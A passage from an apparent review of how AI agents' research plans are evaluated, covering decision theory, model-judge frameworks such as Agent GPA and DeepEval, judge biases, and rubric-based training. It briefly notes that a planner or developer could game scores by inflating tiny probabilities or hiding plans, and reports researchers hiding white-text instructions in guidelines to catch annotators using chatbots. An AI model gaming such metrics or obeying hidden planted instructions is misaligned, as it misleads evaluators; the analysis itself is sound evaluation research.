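Suppose the plan also applies the jailbreaks to the original model, before any refusal training. A fall in accuracy there might be 90% likely if the jailbreaks lower accuracy and 10% likely if the training does. Researchers who began with even odds would then be 90% confident in one of the two hypotheses, whichever result they got. This comparison makes the plan better, even though nobody can say in advance which result would count as a success.

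The order of the steps matters for the same reason. Steinhardt (2018), in *Research as a stochastic decision process*, recommends starting with the tasks that provide the most information per unit of time. Suppose a project needs both a dataset, which takes ten days to build and has a 95% chance of working, and a new algorithm, which takes two days to test and has a 50% chance of working. If the researchers stop at the first failure, testing the algorithm first takes 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 7 days on average, and building the dataset first takes 10 + 0.95 × 2 = 11.9 days. The chance that both parts work is 47.5% in either order, so the success rate doesn't distinguish the two plans.

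There is some evidence that real laboratories benefit from using resources to learn which projects are promising. *Exploit or Explore?* studied how structural biology laboratories, which work out the shapes of molecules, divided their resources among projects. In simulations without this exploration, the laboratories' output and citations fell substantially. These are estimates from a model of the laboratories' behaviour, though, and success is unusually clear in structural biology because researchers either find a molecule's structure or don't.

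### Dependence on the executor

The pilot's 80% accuracy depends as much on the team running it as on the plan. If a less experienced team's pilots are right only 60% of the time and the team follows Plan A exactly, the plan's value falls from 3.8 to −5.4. The plan breaks even at an accuracy of about 72%, so it is worth following for the first team but harmful for the second. Similarly, the reordered bug-fixing plan hurt one model and made no clear difference to another.

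Baron and Hershey met this problem in their medical cases. In a preliminary version of one experiment, people predicting a physician's future competence reasonably cited surgical skill as a reason to consider the outcome, since a patient's death is some evidence that the surgeon was clumsy. In the main version, the researchers therefore specified that the physician making the decision never operates, and that the probabilities apply to one particular hospital's staff. The bias remained but was fairly small (2.9 points on the scale from −30 to 30).

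Few research plans are specific about who will carry them out. An instruction such as "tune the baseline carefully" may be enough for an experienced researcher, but an agent may need the range of settings and the budget. Evaluators who don't specify an executor will probably imagine one, so two of them may disagree about a plan only because one imagined a good laboratory and the other a language model.

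### Equally good plans and changes of plan

Different plans can have the same ex ante value. A rougher pilot that is right 75% of the time and costs 2.7 would also give a value of 3.8, so even an expert could not say which of the two pilots is better. Exact ties are rare in practice, but differences too small for anyone to estimate are common. On Baron and Hershey's rating scale, a 0 meant that the decision and its opposite were equally good, and a 1 meant "correct, but the opposite would be reasonable too". A grader who has to pick a winner from every pair of plans cannot record a tie or near-tie, so some of the resulting disagreement between graders will be noise.

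Good research plans also tend to have branches. If the researchers in Plan A continued regardless of the pilot's result, the plan would be worth −15, which is worse than having no pilot. The plan's advantage comes entirely from the instruction to stop after a negative result. A grader who reads Plan A as a list of steps (pilot, full study, analysis) will miss this.

No plan can list every branch, so researchers also revise their plans as they learn. A revision should be judged by whether it made sense given what the researchers knew at the time, but Baron and Hershey found that people don't reliably judge decisions this way. They asked students in a class on decision-making to imagine that another student was choosing a deck of cards for both of them, with a red card winning each of them $20. One deck was half red, and the other, the "mystery deck", had an unknown mix. The student choosing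 drew from the mystery deck first, replaced the card, and then switched to the half-red deck.

Switching makes sense after a black card, which suggests that the mystery deck has few red cards, and there is a good argument for staying after a red card. But when the other student lost both times, 12 participants became less willing to let that student choose for them again and 3 became more willing. When the student won both times, 13 became more willing and 1 became less willing. The participants tended to lower their opinion of the student whose change of plan was better justified.

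Scoring each version of a plan on the information available when it was written avoids this mistake. An early plan that sensibly leaves its later steps open can then score well, but its value depends even more on the executor, who will have to work out those steps.

### The question and the method

A research plan can fail because its question doesn't matter or because its method can't answer the question. In the formula for ex ante value, the importance of the question mainly affects the utilities, and the soundness of the method mainly affects the probabilities. Because the formula multiplies them, a plan that scores zero on either is worthless, however well it scores on the other. Adding separate marks for importance and rigour would let such a plan get half marks.

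The two are distinct, but the choice of method still depends on what the answer is worth. The table shows the values of Plans A and B when only the payoff changes.

| Payoff from success | Plan A (pilot first) | Plan B (full study at once) | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −8.2 | −25 | Neither |
| 100 | 3.8 | −10 | Plan A |
| 500 | 99.8 | 110 | Plan B |

Plan B is better than Plan A when the payoff exceeds 330, because the expected loss from missing a success is then larger than what the pilot saves. A grader who always rewards a pilot study will be wrong in some of these cases. Benchmarks such as Huang and colleagues' *Idea2Plan* supply the research idea and ask for a plan, so graders mostly don't have to judge the research question. That makes grading easier, but a laboratory choosing among an agent's proposals would need to judge both the question and the plan.

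### Disagreement about probabilities and utilities

The 0.3 in the example has to be estimated. One expert might say 0.25 and another 0.5, and a single study would not settle who was right. Forecasting, in which people or models predict a study's results from its plan, is one way to make such estimates.

Evaluators don't always need to agree on a plan's probability of success to make the same choice. If that probability is p, Plan A is worth 56p − 13 and Plan B is worth 100p − 40. Plan A is the best choice for any p between about 0.23 and 0.61, so the two experts would both choose it despite their different estimates. If one of them had said 0.2, the disagreement would matter, because dropping the direction would be the best choice at that estimate.

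Disagreement about utilities can be harder to resolve, since it may not be about facts. A company may value a result it can sell, while a public funder may care more about a null result that saves other laboratories' time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* discusses another problem, which is that tiny probabilities of enormous benefits can dominate a decision. If the planner adds to Plan B a one-in-10,000 chance of a breakthrough worth 1,000,000, the plan's value rises by 100, more than everything else in the example combined. An evaluator can hardly check whether the chance is one in 10,000 or one in 10 million, and a planner who wants a high score has a reason to claim the larger chance.

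### Can a plan be good apart from its results?

Given these difficulties, a sceptic could argue that "plan quality" has no meaning beyond results. People do research to find things out, and a plan is only a means to that end. The probabilities and many of the utilities in an ex ante value are opinions. When two experts disagree about a plan, only running the study can test their opinions. Scores based on opinion may also favour plans that resemble familiar research and penalize the unusual ones that lead to discoveries. On this view, evaluators should wait for the results and admit that any earlier judgement is a guess.

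Some philosophers hold a similar view about right and wrong. Hajek's *Consequentialism Cluelessness Clumsiness and Counterfactuals* quotes philosophers who define the right act as the one with the best consequences. In a test case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alice buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home, but the bus crashes in a freak accident and the teenager dies. Defenders of the view say that Alice acted wrongly but was blameless. They can also separate the standard of success from the method of choosing. The standard for a stock investment, for instance, is its total return, even if the best method is to buy an index fund without trying to predict returns. A sceptic about plan quality could likewise accept rubrics and expert reviews as methods for choosing plans and still insist that results are the only standard.

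Judging a plan by its expected results instead of its actual results still leaves some practical difficulty. The philosopher Fred Feldman argues that utilitarians who worry that their theory is impractical should not turn to expected utility. Nobody has a full list of a plan's possible consequences and their probabilities, just as nobody knows all the consequences it will actually have.

The plan that would give the best results may not be the best plan to follow, even when everyone agrees on the probabilities. Feldman discusses a well-known example by Frank Jackson, in which a doctor must choose among three drugs. In the usual version, one drug is sure to relieve the patient's illness without fully curing it. Of the other two, one would cure the patient completely and the other would kill him, but the doctor can't tell which is which. The doctor should prescribe the first drug, despite knowing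 that it will not give the best result.

Like the first drug, Plan A is never the best choice in hindsight. If the direction would succeed, Plan B is better because the pilot is unnecessary. If the direction would fail, dropping it at the start is better. Yet Plan A has the highest expected value of the three options. A laboratory that judged plans only by the result of each case would always mark Plan A down, and would have no reason to run pilot studies.

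The sceptic is right that judgements of plan quality must be checked against results in the long run. Ex ante value is an average of results, so if highly rated plans did no better than poorly rated ones over many studies, the ratings would be wrong. Baron and Hershey also accept that outcomes can be legitimate evidence about a decision, because a judge can use them to infer something about what the decision-maker knew and to improve estimates of the probabilities in similar cases. But each result is weak evidence because individual results vary so much. A laboratory would need to try Plan A on about 280 directions before the plan's expected average gain of 3.8 was two standard errors above zero, a common threshold for ruling out luck.

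## Language models as judges of agents' plans

Few laboratories can wait for results on hundreds of research directions before deciding which plans are good, so many developers ask a language model to score the plans. The judge needs neither a formal model of the task nor a reference plan, so it can score almost any written plan. The difficulty is knowing whether the scores reflect the quality of the plans.

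Jia and colleagues, most of whom work at the data company Snowflake, describe such a judge in detail. Their framework, Agent GPA, has a separate judge for each aspect of an agent's work, and they publish the judges' prompts, which show exactly how the scoring works.

### How a judge scores a plan

The plan-quality judge receives a trace and works through it as follows:

1. **Find the plans.** The judge looks for sections labelled as plans. The first is the initial plan and any later ones are replans. If nothing has a label, the judge looks in the agent's reasoning or to-do list, but it may not reconstruct a plan from what the agent did.
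2. **Ignore execution.** The judge assesses the initial plan against the request, the context and the tools available at the time. It must not mention the agent's actions, the tools' results or the final answer.
3. **Apply the criteria.** Does each step use a tool that exists, and the most suitable one? Does any step look up something the agent already knew? Are the steps necessary, clear and in a sensible order?
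4. **Judge each replan against its trigger.** The judge reads what came just before the replan, such as an error message, and decides whether a new plan was justified and whether it deals with that problem.
5. **Report.** The judge copies out the plan, lists its flaws with their locations in the trace, and gives a score from 0 to 3 with reasons.

The prompt also contains examples of flaws that human annotators found. In one, the agent must identify which contributor to OpenCV, a computer-vision library, shares a name with a former Chinese head of government. Its seven-step plan seems sensible but doesn't specify any tools, and the annotator warned that the agent might not use any. In another, two steps failed, and the agent's updated plan was identical to the first.

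The judge is told to ignore the execution, but it can see the whole trace, including how the run ended. The students in Baron and Hershey's study let outcomes affect their ratings even when they thought they shouldn't, and a language model may do the same. Oota and colleagues avoided this problem by giving their judge only the goal, the tools and the first plan. A judge of replans also needs to know what went wrong, but it could be shown the trace only up to each replan.

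Other judges receive the full execution. *MCPEval* (2025), a framework for testing agents that use tools, includes a judge that scores planning from 0 to 1 as one aspect of the whole run. That score may partly reflect how the run ended. In *Learning When to Plan* (2025), GPT-5 mini reads a plan and the actions that followed, then answers yes or no to whether the agent completed the plan, which measures adherence to the plan rather than its quality.

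### When there is no plan to score

Only one of the three agents that Jia and colleagues studied writes its plans into its traces. It produced 117 traces on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web research and other tools. Another 31 traces came from SWE-bench, where a coding agent relied mostly on a Python environment and wrote no high-level plan into its trace. The last 17 came from Snowflake's own data-analysis agent. That agent may well have planned, but its software did not pass planning steps on to the trace at the time, so the judge could not read them.

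A metric that runs automatically on every trace needs a rule for traces that contain no plan. DeepEval's *Plan Quality* describes one such metric, part of a software library for testing AI applications. By default, a language model extracts the task and the plan, including any plan implied by the agent's reasoning, and scores from 0 to 1 how well the plan suits the task. If it finds no plan, the trace passes with a score of 1.

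The rule for scoring traces without a plan can affect an agent's average more than the quality of its plans does. Suppose an agent states a plan in 40 of 100 traces, and those plans score 0.6 on average. DeepEval gives a missing plan 1, so the agent's average over all the traces is 0.84. One version of Jia and colleagues' prompt gives a missing plan 0, which would make the average 0.24. Under DeepEval's rule, a developer could raise the average to 1 by hiding the 40 plans.

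Giving a score of 1 to a trace that shows no plan avoids penalizing an agent for not planning a task too simple to need it, while a score of 0 avoids rewarding an agent for not showing its plan. But neither score measures the quality of a plan, so it would be clearer to leave these traces out of the average and report how many there were. DeepEval's developers warn that unexpected perfect scores usually mean that the trace isn't exposing the planning steps.

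The library also offers a version in which a specialized model called Jev judges whether the plan would accomplish the whole task, whether every step is clear, necessary and in order, and how good the plan is on a five-level scale. The first judgment has a weight of 2, and the other two have a weight of 1 each. If the five levels are evenly spaced, a plan that misses a requirement but has clear steps and an overall rating of "good" scores (0 + 1 + 0.75)/4, or about 0.44, and fails at the default pass mark of 0.5. A complete plan with one vague step and the same rating scores about 0.69 and passes.

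### How well the plan-quality judge did

Experts had already marked 570 errors in the GAIA traces for a dataset called TRAIL. Two annotators assigned each error to one or more of the GPA metrics, and a third checked their work. Jia and colleagues used 58 of the traces, with 289 errors, to develop their judges, and kept the other 59, with 281 errors, for testing. The judges ran on Claude Sonnet 4. Their prompts define scores of 0 and 3 strictly and scores of 1 and 2 more loosely.

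Together, the judges found 267 of the 281 test errors (95%) and cited the right place in the trace for 241 (86%). A single judge with one general prompt found at most 154 and located at most 138. Snowflake's own account of the work, *What's Your Agent's GPA?*, calls the detection rate near-human. Only 14 of the 281 errors were plan-quality errors, however, so the result is mostly about execution.

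The table gives the test results for six of the seven metrics. It omits goal fulfilment, which is whether the agent's work satisfies the user's goal. Precision is the share of a judge's flags that match an error the annotators assigned to that metric, and recall is the share of those errors that the judge flags. Correlation compares the judge's scores with a person's, and alpha compares repeated runs of the same judge. The error counts add up to more than 281 because one error can belong to several metrics.

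| Metric | What it assesses | Errors | Precision | Recall | Correlation | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan quality | Whether the plan suits the goal | 14 | 0.370 | 0.714 | 0.672 | 0.628 |
| Tool selection | Whether the agent chose suitable tools | 104 | 0.647 | 0.971 | 0.895 | 0.907 |
| Plan adherence | Whether the actions followed the plan | 65 | 0.523 | 0.892 | 0.917 | 0.827 |
| Tool calling | Whether the agent used tools correctly and read their results faithfully | 128 | 0.879 | 0.969 | 0.706 | 0.878 |
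| Logical consistency | Whether each step follows from what came before | 140 | 0.763 | 0.829 | 0.764 | 0.732 |
| Execution efficiency | Whether the agent avoided wasted work | 119 | 0.760 | 0.933 | 0.623 | 0.934 |

The plan-quality judge has the lowest precision, recall and alpha. Its precision and recall imply that it flagged 27 plan errors, 10 of which were among the 14 that the annotators had marked. Jia and colleagues also report 92.5% accuracy for this judge, but a judge that never flagged a plan error would have scored 95%, because it would have been right about the 267 cases without one.

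Jia and colleagues think that the true precision is higher. When they reviewed the results by hand, they found that the judges had flagged some errors that the annotators had missed, and these had been counted as false alarms. The recall is uncertain because it is based on only 14 errors. By a standard calculation, the true figure could be anywhere from about 45% to 88%.

The low count of plan errors does not necessarily mean that the agents planned well. Snowflake describes tool selection as a special case of plan quality, and the test set has 104 tool-selection errors. Agents may have made many of these choices during the run rather than in the plan, but counting even some of them as plan errors would raise the count noticeably. The experts were also marking what went wrong in each run, so they may have overlooked weak plans that did no visible harm.

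The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.672 with the human scores, so the two share about 45% of their variation. The judge was within one point of the human score on 96.6% of traces, but this is an easy standard on a four-point scale. A judge that gave every plan a 2 would meet it unless the human score was 0. Cohen's kappa was 0.495, also the lowest of the six.

### Tuning the judge's prompt

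A judge can give consistent scores and still fail to catch errors, for example by missing the same four plan errors on every run. Jia and colleagues tried to improve error detection and consistency separately.

They used GEPA, a program that rewrites prompts based on earlier mistakes, to improve the prompt for catching errors. They also replaced the people who had checked the judge's output with another language model, which was stricter. This change alone lowered the recall of the hand-written plan-quality prompt from 71.4% to 52.4%. With the same checker, GEPA's prompt reached 76.2%. Averaged over three runs, the hand-written prompt caught about 7 of the 14 errors and GEPA's caught about 11.

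Under the new prompt, a plan has a serious flaw if it doesn't name the tool for each step. For example, "Retrieve the commit history from GitHub" is wrong because the agent should say that it will use its search agent. Naming the tool is a reasonable requirement for an agent that may otherwise invent the commit history, but few people would expect it in a plan written for human researchers. The judge has become better at finding what annotators disliked about one agent's plans, but this improvement may not carry over to plans in general.

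To measure consistency, Jia and colleagues had each judge score the same traces five times. The plan-quality judge's scores for a trace typically varied by about half a point on the scale from 0 to 3. They then revised the prompt with OpenEvolve, which asks a language model for variations on a prompt and keeps those that do best on a chosen measure. The measure they chose was based mainly on how consistent the scores were. This raised alpha from 0.628 to 0.814. The final prompt includes fixed scores for typical cases, such as 2.7 for a solid plan with one minor flaw, and an instruction to choose the lower range when in doubt.

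A prompt could also produce steady scores by making the judge give nearly every plan the same mark. To prevent this, Jia and colleagues penalized prompt variations whose average scores differed from the original prompt's. Because the standard was the original judge's scores rather than human ratings, if that judge regularly overrated a certain kind of plan, the tuned judge would probably overrate it more consistently.

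### Biases of model judges

Most research on the biases of model judges concerns answers to questions, so it is only indirect evidence about plans. The best-known bias is a preference for longer answers, and recent findings about it conflict. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 judgements from 21 models. The correlation between length and the judge's choice was below 0.011 for every model on pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a widely used set with human verdicts. They suggest that the bias has shrunk since 2023, but they used a single set of instructions and warn against generalizing.

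Other researchers still find length bias. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that most of the models it tested preferred longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter ones. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), which studies judges that handle images as well as text, compared answers with wordier versions that had the same meaning, and some judges strongly favoured the wordier versions. This comparison is a better test of length bias than a correlation over ordinary pairs, in which the longer answer may also have better content.

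Length bias is especially hard to correct when judging plans, because an agent may need the extra detail and the judge may be right to prefer the longer plan. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) lists two common remedies: adjusting scores for length and adding a criterion that penalizes unnecessary length. Adjusting scores could penalize a plan for specifying its controls. Adding a criterion seems safer, although the judge then has to decide which details are unnecessary.

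Model judges may also be too lenient. AgentRewardBench (Lù et al., 2025) found that they often overestimate agents' success and miss details in long traces. Plan scores were also high in Oota and colleagues' study. On household tasks, nine of the ten combinations of model and planning method averaged between 2.44 and 2.84 out of 3, and plan quality was only weakly linked to success. The plans may have been good, but scores this high and close together don't help much in choosing between them.

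Model judges can also be strict. Jia and colleagues told theirs to be critical, and its 17 unmatched flags may mean it was sometimes too harsh. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) describes judges as inconsistently strict when the criteria are vague. It recommends adjusting the judge's prompt by comparing its marks with experts' marks, and letting the judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks evidence for a verdict.

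Judges may also reward fluent writing. According to *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, they give credit for a confident, authoritative tone even when the content is wrong. This is worrying for plans because they contain promises rather than results. For example, a clumsy sentence that names two confounders and explains how to measure them is a better plan than "We will rigorously control for confounders", even though it sounds worse.

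The evidence on self-preference, the tendency to favour one's own output, is mixed. *MM-JudgeBias* found that judges tended to give their own answers higher scores. In *Judging the Judges*, judges' preferences between model families varied, and they did not consistently favour their own family. Using a different model as the judge is a simple precaution. Oota and colleagues, for example, had a Gemma model score plans by DeepSeek and Qwen models. This doesn't guarantee independence, since models from different companies may still miss the same flaws.

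A judge comparing two plans may also prefer whichever comes first (or second). The usual remedy is to show each pair in both orders. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), a study of when AI companions should mention what they remember, balanced the order, hid which system had produced each answer, and used two judges. It still cautions that a method can change an answer's style in ways a judge likes, and that agreement between the judges does not show that users would agree with them.

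### Consistency and validity

A judge is consistent if it gives similar scores to the same plan each time, and valid if the scores reflect the plan's quality. Norman and colleagues found judges that were consistent without being valid. Qwen 3 8B gave nearly identical verdicts on repeated runs, with a reliability of 0.992. But when each answer appeared equally often in both positions, the model chose the same position about 69% of the time. Repeating the test could not reveal this bias because it recurred each time.

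Agreement among several judges has the same weakness. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), people and models scored legal reasoning about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. On comprehensiveness, the three model judges agreed much more than the three people did (alpha of 0.41 against 0.09), yet each model's correlation with the people's average was only between 0.16 and 0.33. These correlations are low partly because the people agreed so little that their average is a noisy standard. By a rough calculation, even a perfect judge might reach a correlation of only about 0.5 with it.

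High agreement with people can be misleading as well. In Norman and colleagues' study, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the human verdict on 84.9% of MT-Bench pairs, excluding those that people called ties, but its chance-corrected agreement (kappa) was only 0.511. A judge's rank on one kind of material was also a poor guide to its rank on others. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 models on MT-Bench but near the bottom on JudgeBench, which tests whether judges can recognize objectively correct answers. Good results on chat answers are therefore little reason to trust a model to judge plans.

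Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose a more direct test in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*. A valid judge should keep its verdict when an edit doesn't affect the quality being judged, and change it when a small edit does. The judges they tested scored 0.945 for stability under harmless edits but only 0.319 for responding to edits that mattered. In the delivery plan described earlier, rewording "load the package" as "put the package on the truck" shouldn't affect the score, but deleting the step should lower it sharply.

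This kind of test would also deal with the shortage of plan errors. A researcher could damage good plans, as He and colleagues did to make 1,150 faulty ones, and give a judge both versions. With 100 planted errors, a recall of 71% would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, compared with more than 20 for Jia and colleagues' 14 natural errors. Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, so researchers would still need to test the judge on real plans that experts had marked.

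Someone also has to know which changes make a plan worse. This is obvious when a loading step is missing but less so for research. In the jailbreak study, comparing against the original model lets researchers tell whether the jailbreaks or the refusal training reduced accuracy. A plan without that comparison could still have clear, necessary and well-ordered steps, so a judge that correctly applied the GPA criteria, which are about steps and tools, might give it a 3.

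## Rubrics extracted from published papers

A judge is less likely to miss an omission like this if it has a rubric for that study. The rubric that Huang and colleagues used for the jailbreak study includes a question about whether the plan defines a baseline for the model's accuracy without refusal training. The judge only has to check whether the plan has a baseline, without working out that the study needs one. The question could be stricter, since a plan can pass it without applying the jailbreaks to the original model, but a plan with no baseline would lose marks.

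Experts could write such rubrics by hand, but doing so for thousands of studies would be impractical, so several groups have extracted them from published papers. A language model reads a finished paper, reconstructs the researchers' original goal, and lists criteria that any sound plan for that goal should meet. A planner, usually another model, receives only the goal and writes a plan. A model judge then grades the plan against the criteria.

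### From a finished paper to a rubric

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) used this method at Meta to build ResearchPlanGen, a dataset of research goals from machine learning, medicine and recent preprints in eight subjects. The machine-learning part has 6,872 training goals and 685 test goals, with one goal per paper.

Llama 4 Maverick first reads a paper and describes up to three ideas in it that seem new. For each idea, it writes a research goal describing the researchers' situation when they needed the idea, including their constraints but without unnecessary hints. It then lists 15 features that a plan for this goal must have. It may not list results, which no planner could predict, or minor details of the paper's solution, because other solutions might be equally valid. It also summarizes the paper's own approach as a reference solution.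 Finally, Claude Sonnet 4 cuts the 15 features to 10 and picks the best goal from each paper.

One resulting goal is to improve the documentation that language models read when they use software tools. This documentation was meant for people and is often incomplete or wrong. The planner must design an automated system that repeatedly revises it based on what happens when a model tries to use the tools. The table shows six of the ten criteria, shortened.

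| Criterion | Relation to the goal |
|---|---|
| The system needs no manual work | Stated in the goal |
| It can handle many tools without using far more resources | Mostly stated in the goal |
| It tries out a wide variety of ways to use each tool | Unstated, but hard to do without |
| It copes with complicated settings and likely errors | Unstated, but hard to do without |
| It works with different language models | Unstated, and desirable |
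| It decides when to stop revising by comparing consecutive versions of the documentation | Unstated, and one of several reasonable choices |

Applied literally, the last criterion would fail a plan that stops revising the documentation when models no longer improve on a separate set of test tasks. This stopping rule is arguably better than the one the criterion requires, since the documentation is meant to help models use the tools. Goel and colleagues tell the judge that a plan may make different design choices from the reference solution if they are valid and well supported, so whether the plan passes depends on how the judge reconciles that instruction with the criterion's wording.

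### Yes-or-no questions about 200 papers

Huang and colleagues built their main benchmark from 200 papers that received special recognition at ICML 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. They excluded papers that were public before October 2024, the training cutoff of the newest model they tested, so that the models could not recall the published studies. OpenAI's o4-mini extracted an idea from each abstract and a plan from each full paper, and the rubric came from that plan.

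Each rubric has five sections: introduction, key literature, methods, experimental design, and resources and ethics. The scoring is simple:

section score = questions answered "yes" / questions in the section

paper score = average of the five section scores

The benchmark score is the average over all papers. Every section has the same weight, so a question is worth more in a section with fewer questions. The jailbreak rubric has 16 questions on the introduction, worth 1.25 points each out of 100, and 7 on resources and ethics, worth about 2.9 points each. A plan therefore gains more than twice as much for mentioning data licences as for asking whether jailbreaks reduce performance at all.

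The two people who marked 30 plans by hand agreed well (the kappa of 0.768 given earlier), and a third person settled their disagreements. Huang and colleagues then compared five models' answers with the human verdicts. The table shows precision and recall for "yes" answers, measured against those verdicts.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 | Cost per plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.771 | 0.878 | 0.821 | $0.01 |
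| GPT-4.1 | 0.744 | 0.911 | 0.819 | $0.07 |
| o4-mini | 0.858 | 0.918 | 0.887 | $0.10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.736 | 0.970 | 0.837 | $0.07 |
| GPT-5 | 0.918 | 0.956 | 0.937 | $0.17 |

All five were lenient, wrongly answering "yes" more often than they wrongly answered "no". GPT-5-mini rarely answered "no" when the correct answer was "yes", but about a quarter of its "yes" answers were wrong. Huang and colleagues chose o4-mini for the main experiment, where it answered 89.6% of questions correctly by the human standard. The same model had extracted the material for the rubrics and was also one of the planners under test. It finished behind GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, so any advantage from these other roles was not enough to put it first.

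The next table gives the benchmark scores for seven of the planners. The first column is for a one-line request with section headings, and the second is for fuller instructions with an example plan. In the third, the model could search arXiv, a preprint site, up to five times and read summaries of up to five papers.

| Planner | Short request | Instructions and example | Search agent |
|---|---|---|---|
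| GPT-5 | 62.0 | 63.2 | 61.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 56.7 | 59.5 | 61.1 |
| o4-mini | 45.7 | 50.2 | 49.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 36.7 | 37.8 | 35.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.9 | 40.8 | 47.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 34.7 | 42.8 | 44.3 |
| Phi-4 | 19.3 | 23.2 | 18.6 |

The researchers' conclusion that the search agent did no better than the simpler methods holds for GPT-5, but GPT-4.1 gained 6.6 points over its best result without search. The searches often returned distracting material. In one case, the agent searched by title and authors for a 2015 paper on prediction and public policy and got only papers from 2016 or later. Without search, GPT-5 had recalled the 2015 paper but got one author wrong.

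A later test suggests that the search setup was the problem. Huang and colleagues built a new benchmark from 100 ICML 2026 papers. GPT-5.5 scored 62.0 on its own. It scored 75.1 when it ran inside Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents, with a better tool for finding and reading papers, which it called about 21 times per plan. Its largest gain was on key literature, from 17.5 to 40.5.

A planner with a search tool might find the source paper and copy its plan, in which case a high score might only show that the planner is good at finding papers. In small trials, Huang and colleagues found that a search engine could retrieve the paper from the research idea alone. They therefore blocked the source paper, every paper that cites it, and anything published after the conference deadline. In the later test, they relied on a cut-off date.

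Longer plans also have an advantage because they have more chances to mention items in the rubric. When Huang and colleagues allowed longer answers, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini wrote more and scored higher. GPT-5 kept its lead whether the researchers encouraged or restricted length, so length doesn't explain why it ranked first.

### Rewarding plans instead of results

Goel and colleagues used their rubrics to train a planner as well as to test it. In reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at a task and receives a reward for each, and training makes the kinds of attempt that earned higher rewards more likely. Rewarding the plan itself avoids the need to carry out each plan, which would be slow and expensive and, in medicine, could put patients at risk. It also avoids rewarding a poor plan that happened to succeed.

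The planner was Qwen3-30B, an openly available model from Alibaba, and the grader was a copy of the same model that did not change during training. The grader can be useful even though it is no more capable than the planner, because it sees the criteria and the reference solution. For each criterion, it finds the relevant part of the plan and checks it against seven guidelines:

1. It covers everything in the criterion.
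2. It explains in specific terms how to do the work.
3. It has no important flaw that the planner overlooked.
4. It gives good reasons for its choices.
5. It doesn't take more money or effort than necessary.
6. It raises no ethical problems.
7. It is consistent with the rest of the plan.

A criterion counts as satisfied only if the grader finds no violation of any guideline. The reward is then

reward = satisfied criteria / total criteria − penalty

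The penalty is 1 if the plan is longer than 750 words or lacks the required format, and 0 otherwise. A 700-word plan that satisfies 6 of 10 criteria scores 0.6, while an 800-word plan that satisfies all 10 scores 0. Goel and colleagues added the limit because plans had become much longer in their early experiments.

Both the specific criteria and the general guidelines seem to matter. In trials with a smaller planner, graded by Claude Sonnet 4, training with both raised the share of satisfied criteria from 12.0% to 29.7%, compared with 20.9% for training with only the guidelines and 19.8% with only the criteria. This test favours the planner trained on both because it uses the same kind of rubric as the training. But when a panel of three models compared whole plans without the rubrics, that planner's plans still won 63.4% of comparisons with the guidelines-only version and 69.1% with the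 criteria-only version.

Training a model to imitate plans from papers lowered its score in both studies. The score of Goel and colleagues' small planner fell from 12.0% to 3.4% after training on the reference solutions, because it copied their style but failed to meet even the stated requirements. Huang and colleagues' GPT-4.1 fell from 40.8 to 31.6 after training on 2,000 pairs of ideas and plans. Most of that loss was in resources and ethics, which papers often leave out. These results give some support to using papers as a source of criteria rather than as plans to copy.

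### What experts thought of the trained planner

Goel and colleagues recruited 25 machine-learning experts, from graduate students to senior practitioners, to compare plans from the original and trained models for 100 goals. Three experts judged each pair, with 45 minutes allocated per judgement. After catching an annotator using a language model during a pilot, the researchers hid instructions in white text in the guidelines, such as to include a particular phrase, to expose anyone who pasted the task into a chatbot.

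The experts preferred the trained model's plans in 70.0% of judgements (±5.3 points). Where all three experts agreed, the trained model won 31 to 2. Its plans averaged 7.89 out of 10, compared with 7.31 for the original model's, on a scale where 8 means a clear plan with only minor mistakes. According to the abstract of the conference version of *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, experts also preferred the trained model's plans to those of Grok-4-Thinking, a much larger model from xAI, for 59.6% of goals.

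| Question put to the experts | Trained model preferred |
|---|---|
| Which plan better addresses the requirements? | 77.1% |
| Which would lead to better research outcomes? | 73.4% |
| Which is the sounder investigation? | 72.5% |
| Which makes it clearer what to do, how and why? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible, with less unnecessary complexity? | 36.4% |

The figure for research outcomes is a prediction, since nobody carried out the plans. The last two rows show a drawback of the training. The trained model's plans included more rigorous tests but also more unnecessary steps, and the experts found them somewhat less clear. Both problems matter when a plan has to be carried out, especially by an agent that won't recognize which steps it can skip.

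Goel and colleagues suggest that the Qwen grader judged cost and effort poorly. The criteria may also have contributed. Each describes something a plan should include, so a planner can usually raise its score by adding a step, and only one of the seven guidelines discourages this. The trials with the smaller planner are consistent with this explanation. Overall, the panel of models usually preferred the planner trained on criteria and guidelines to the one trained on guidelines alone, but it judged the first planner's plans more feasible in only 16.2% of comparisons.

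### Agreement on single criteria and on whole plans

Goel and colleagues also had GPT-5-Thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 choose the better plan in each pair the experts had judged. The models' majority verdict matched the experts' on 69.2% of goals, with a kappa of 0.297. This kappa isn't directly comparable with the 0.768 from Huang and colleagues' annotators, which measures agreement between two people on whether a plan contains a particular item.

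The first task is easier because a judge can usually find the evidence in the text, for example by checking whether the plan defines a baseline. To choose between whole plans, a judge has to weigh a more rigorous test against a study that is harder to run, and experts also disagree about such trade-offs. The trained model also won most of the comparisons, which makes chance agreement high. Chance agreement works out to about 56% from the published figures, so 69.2% is only a modest improvement.

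The experts and the models agreed less on individual criteria than on whole plans. When the experts marked the plans against the ten criteria for each goal, the models' majority agreed with only about 45% of their marks, with a kappa between 0.14 and 0.16. The models agreed with about 97% of the experts' "failed" marks but only about a third of their "satisfied" marks. Although the experts were told to be strict, they generally passed a criterion if the plan dealt with it at all, whereas the models failed it if they found a violation of any guideline.

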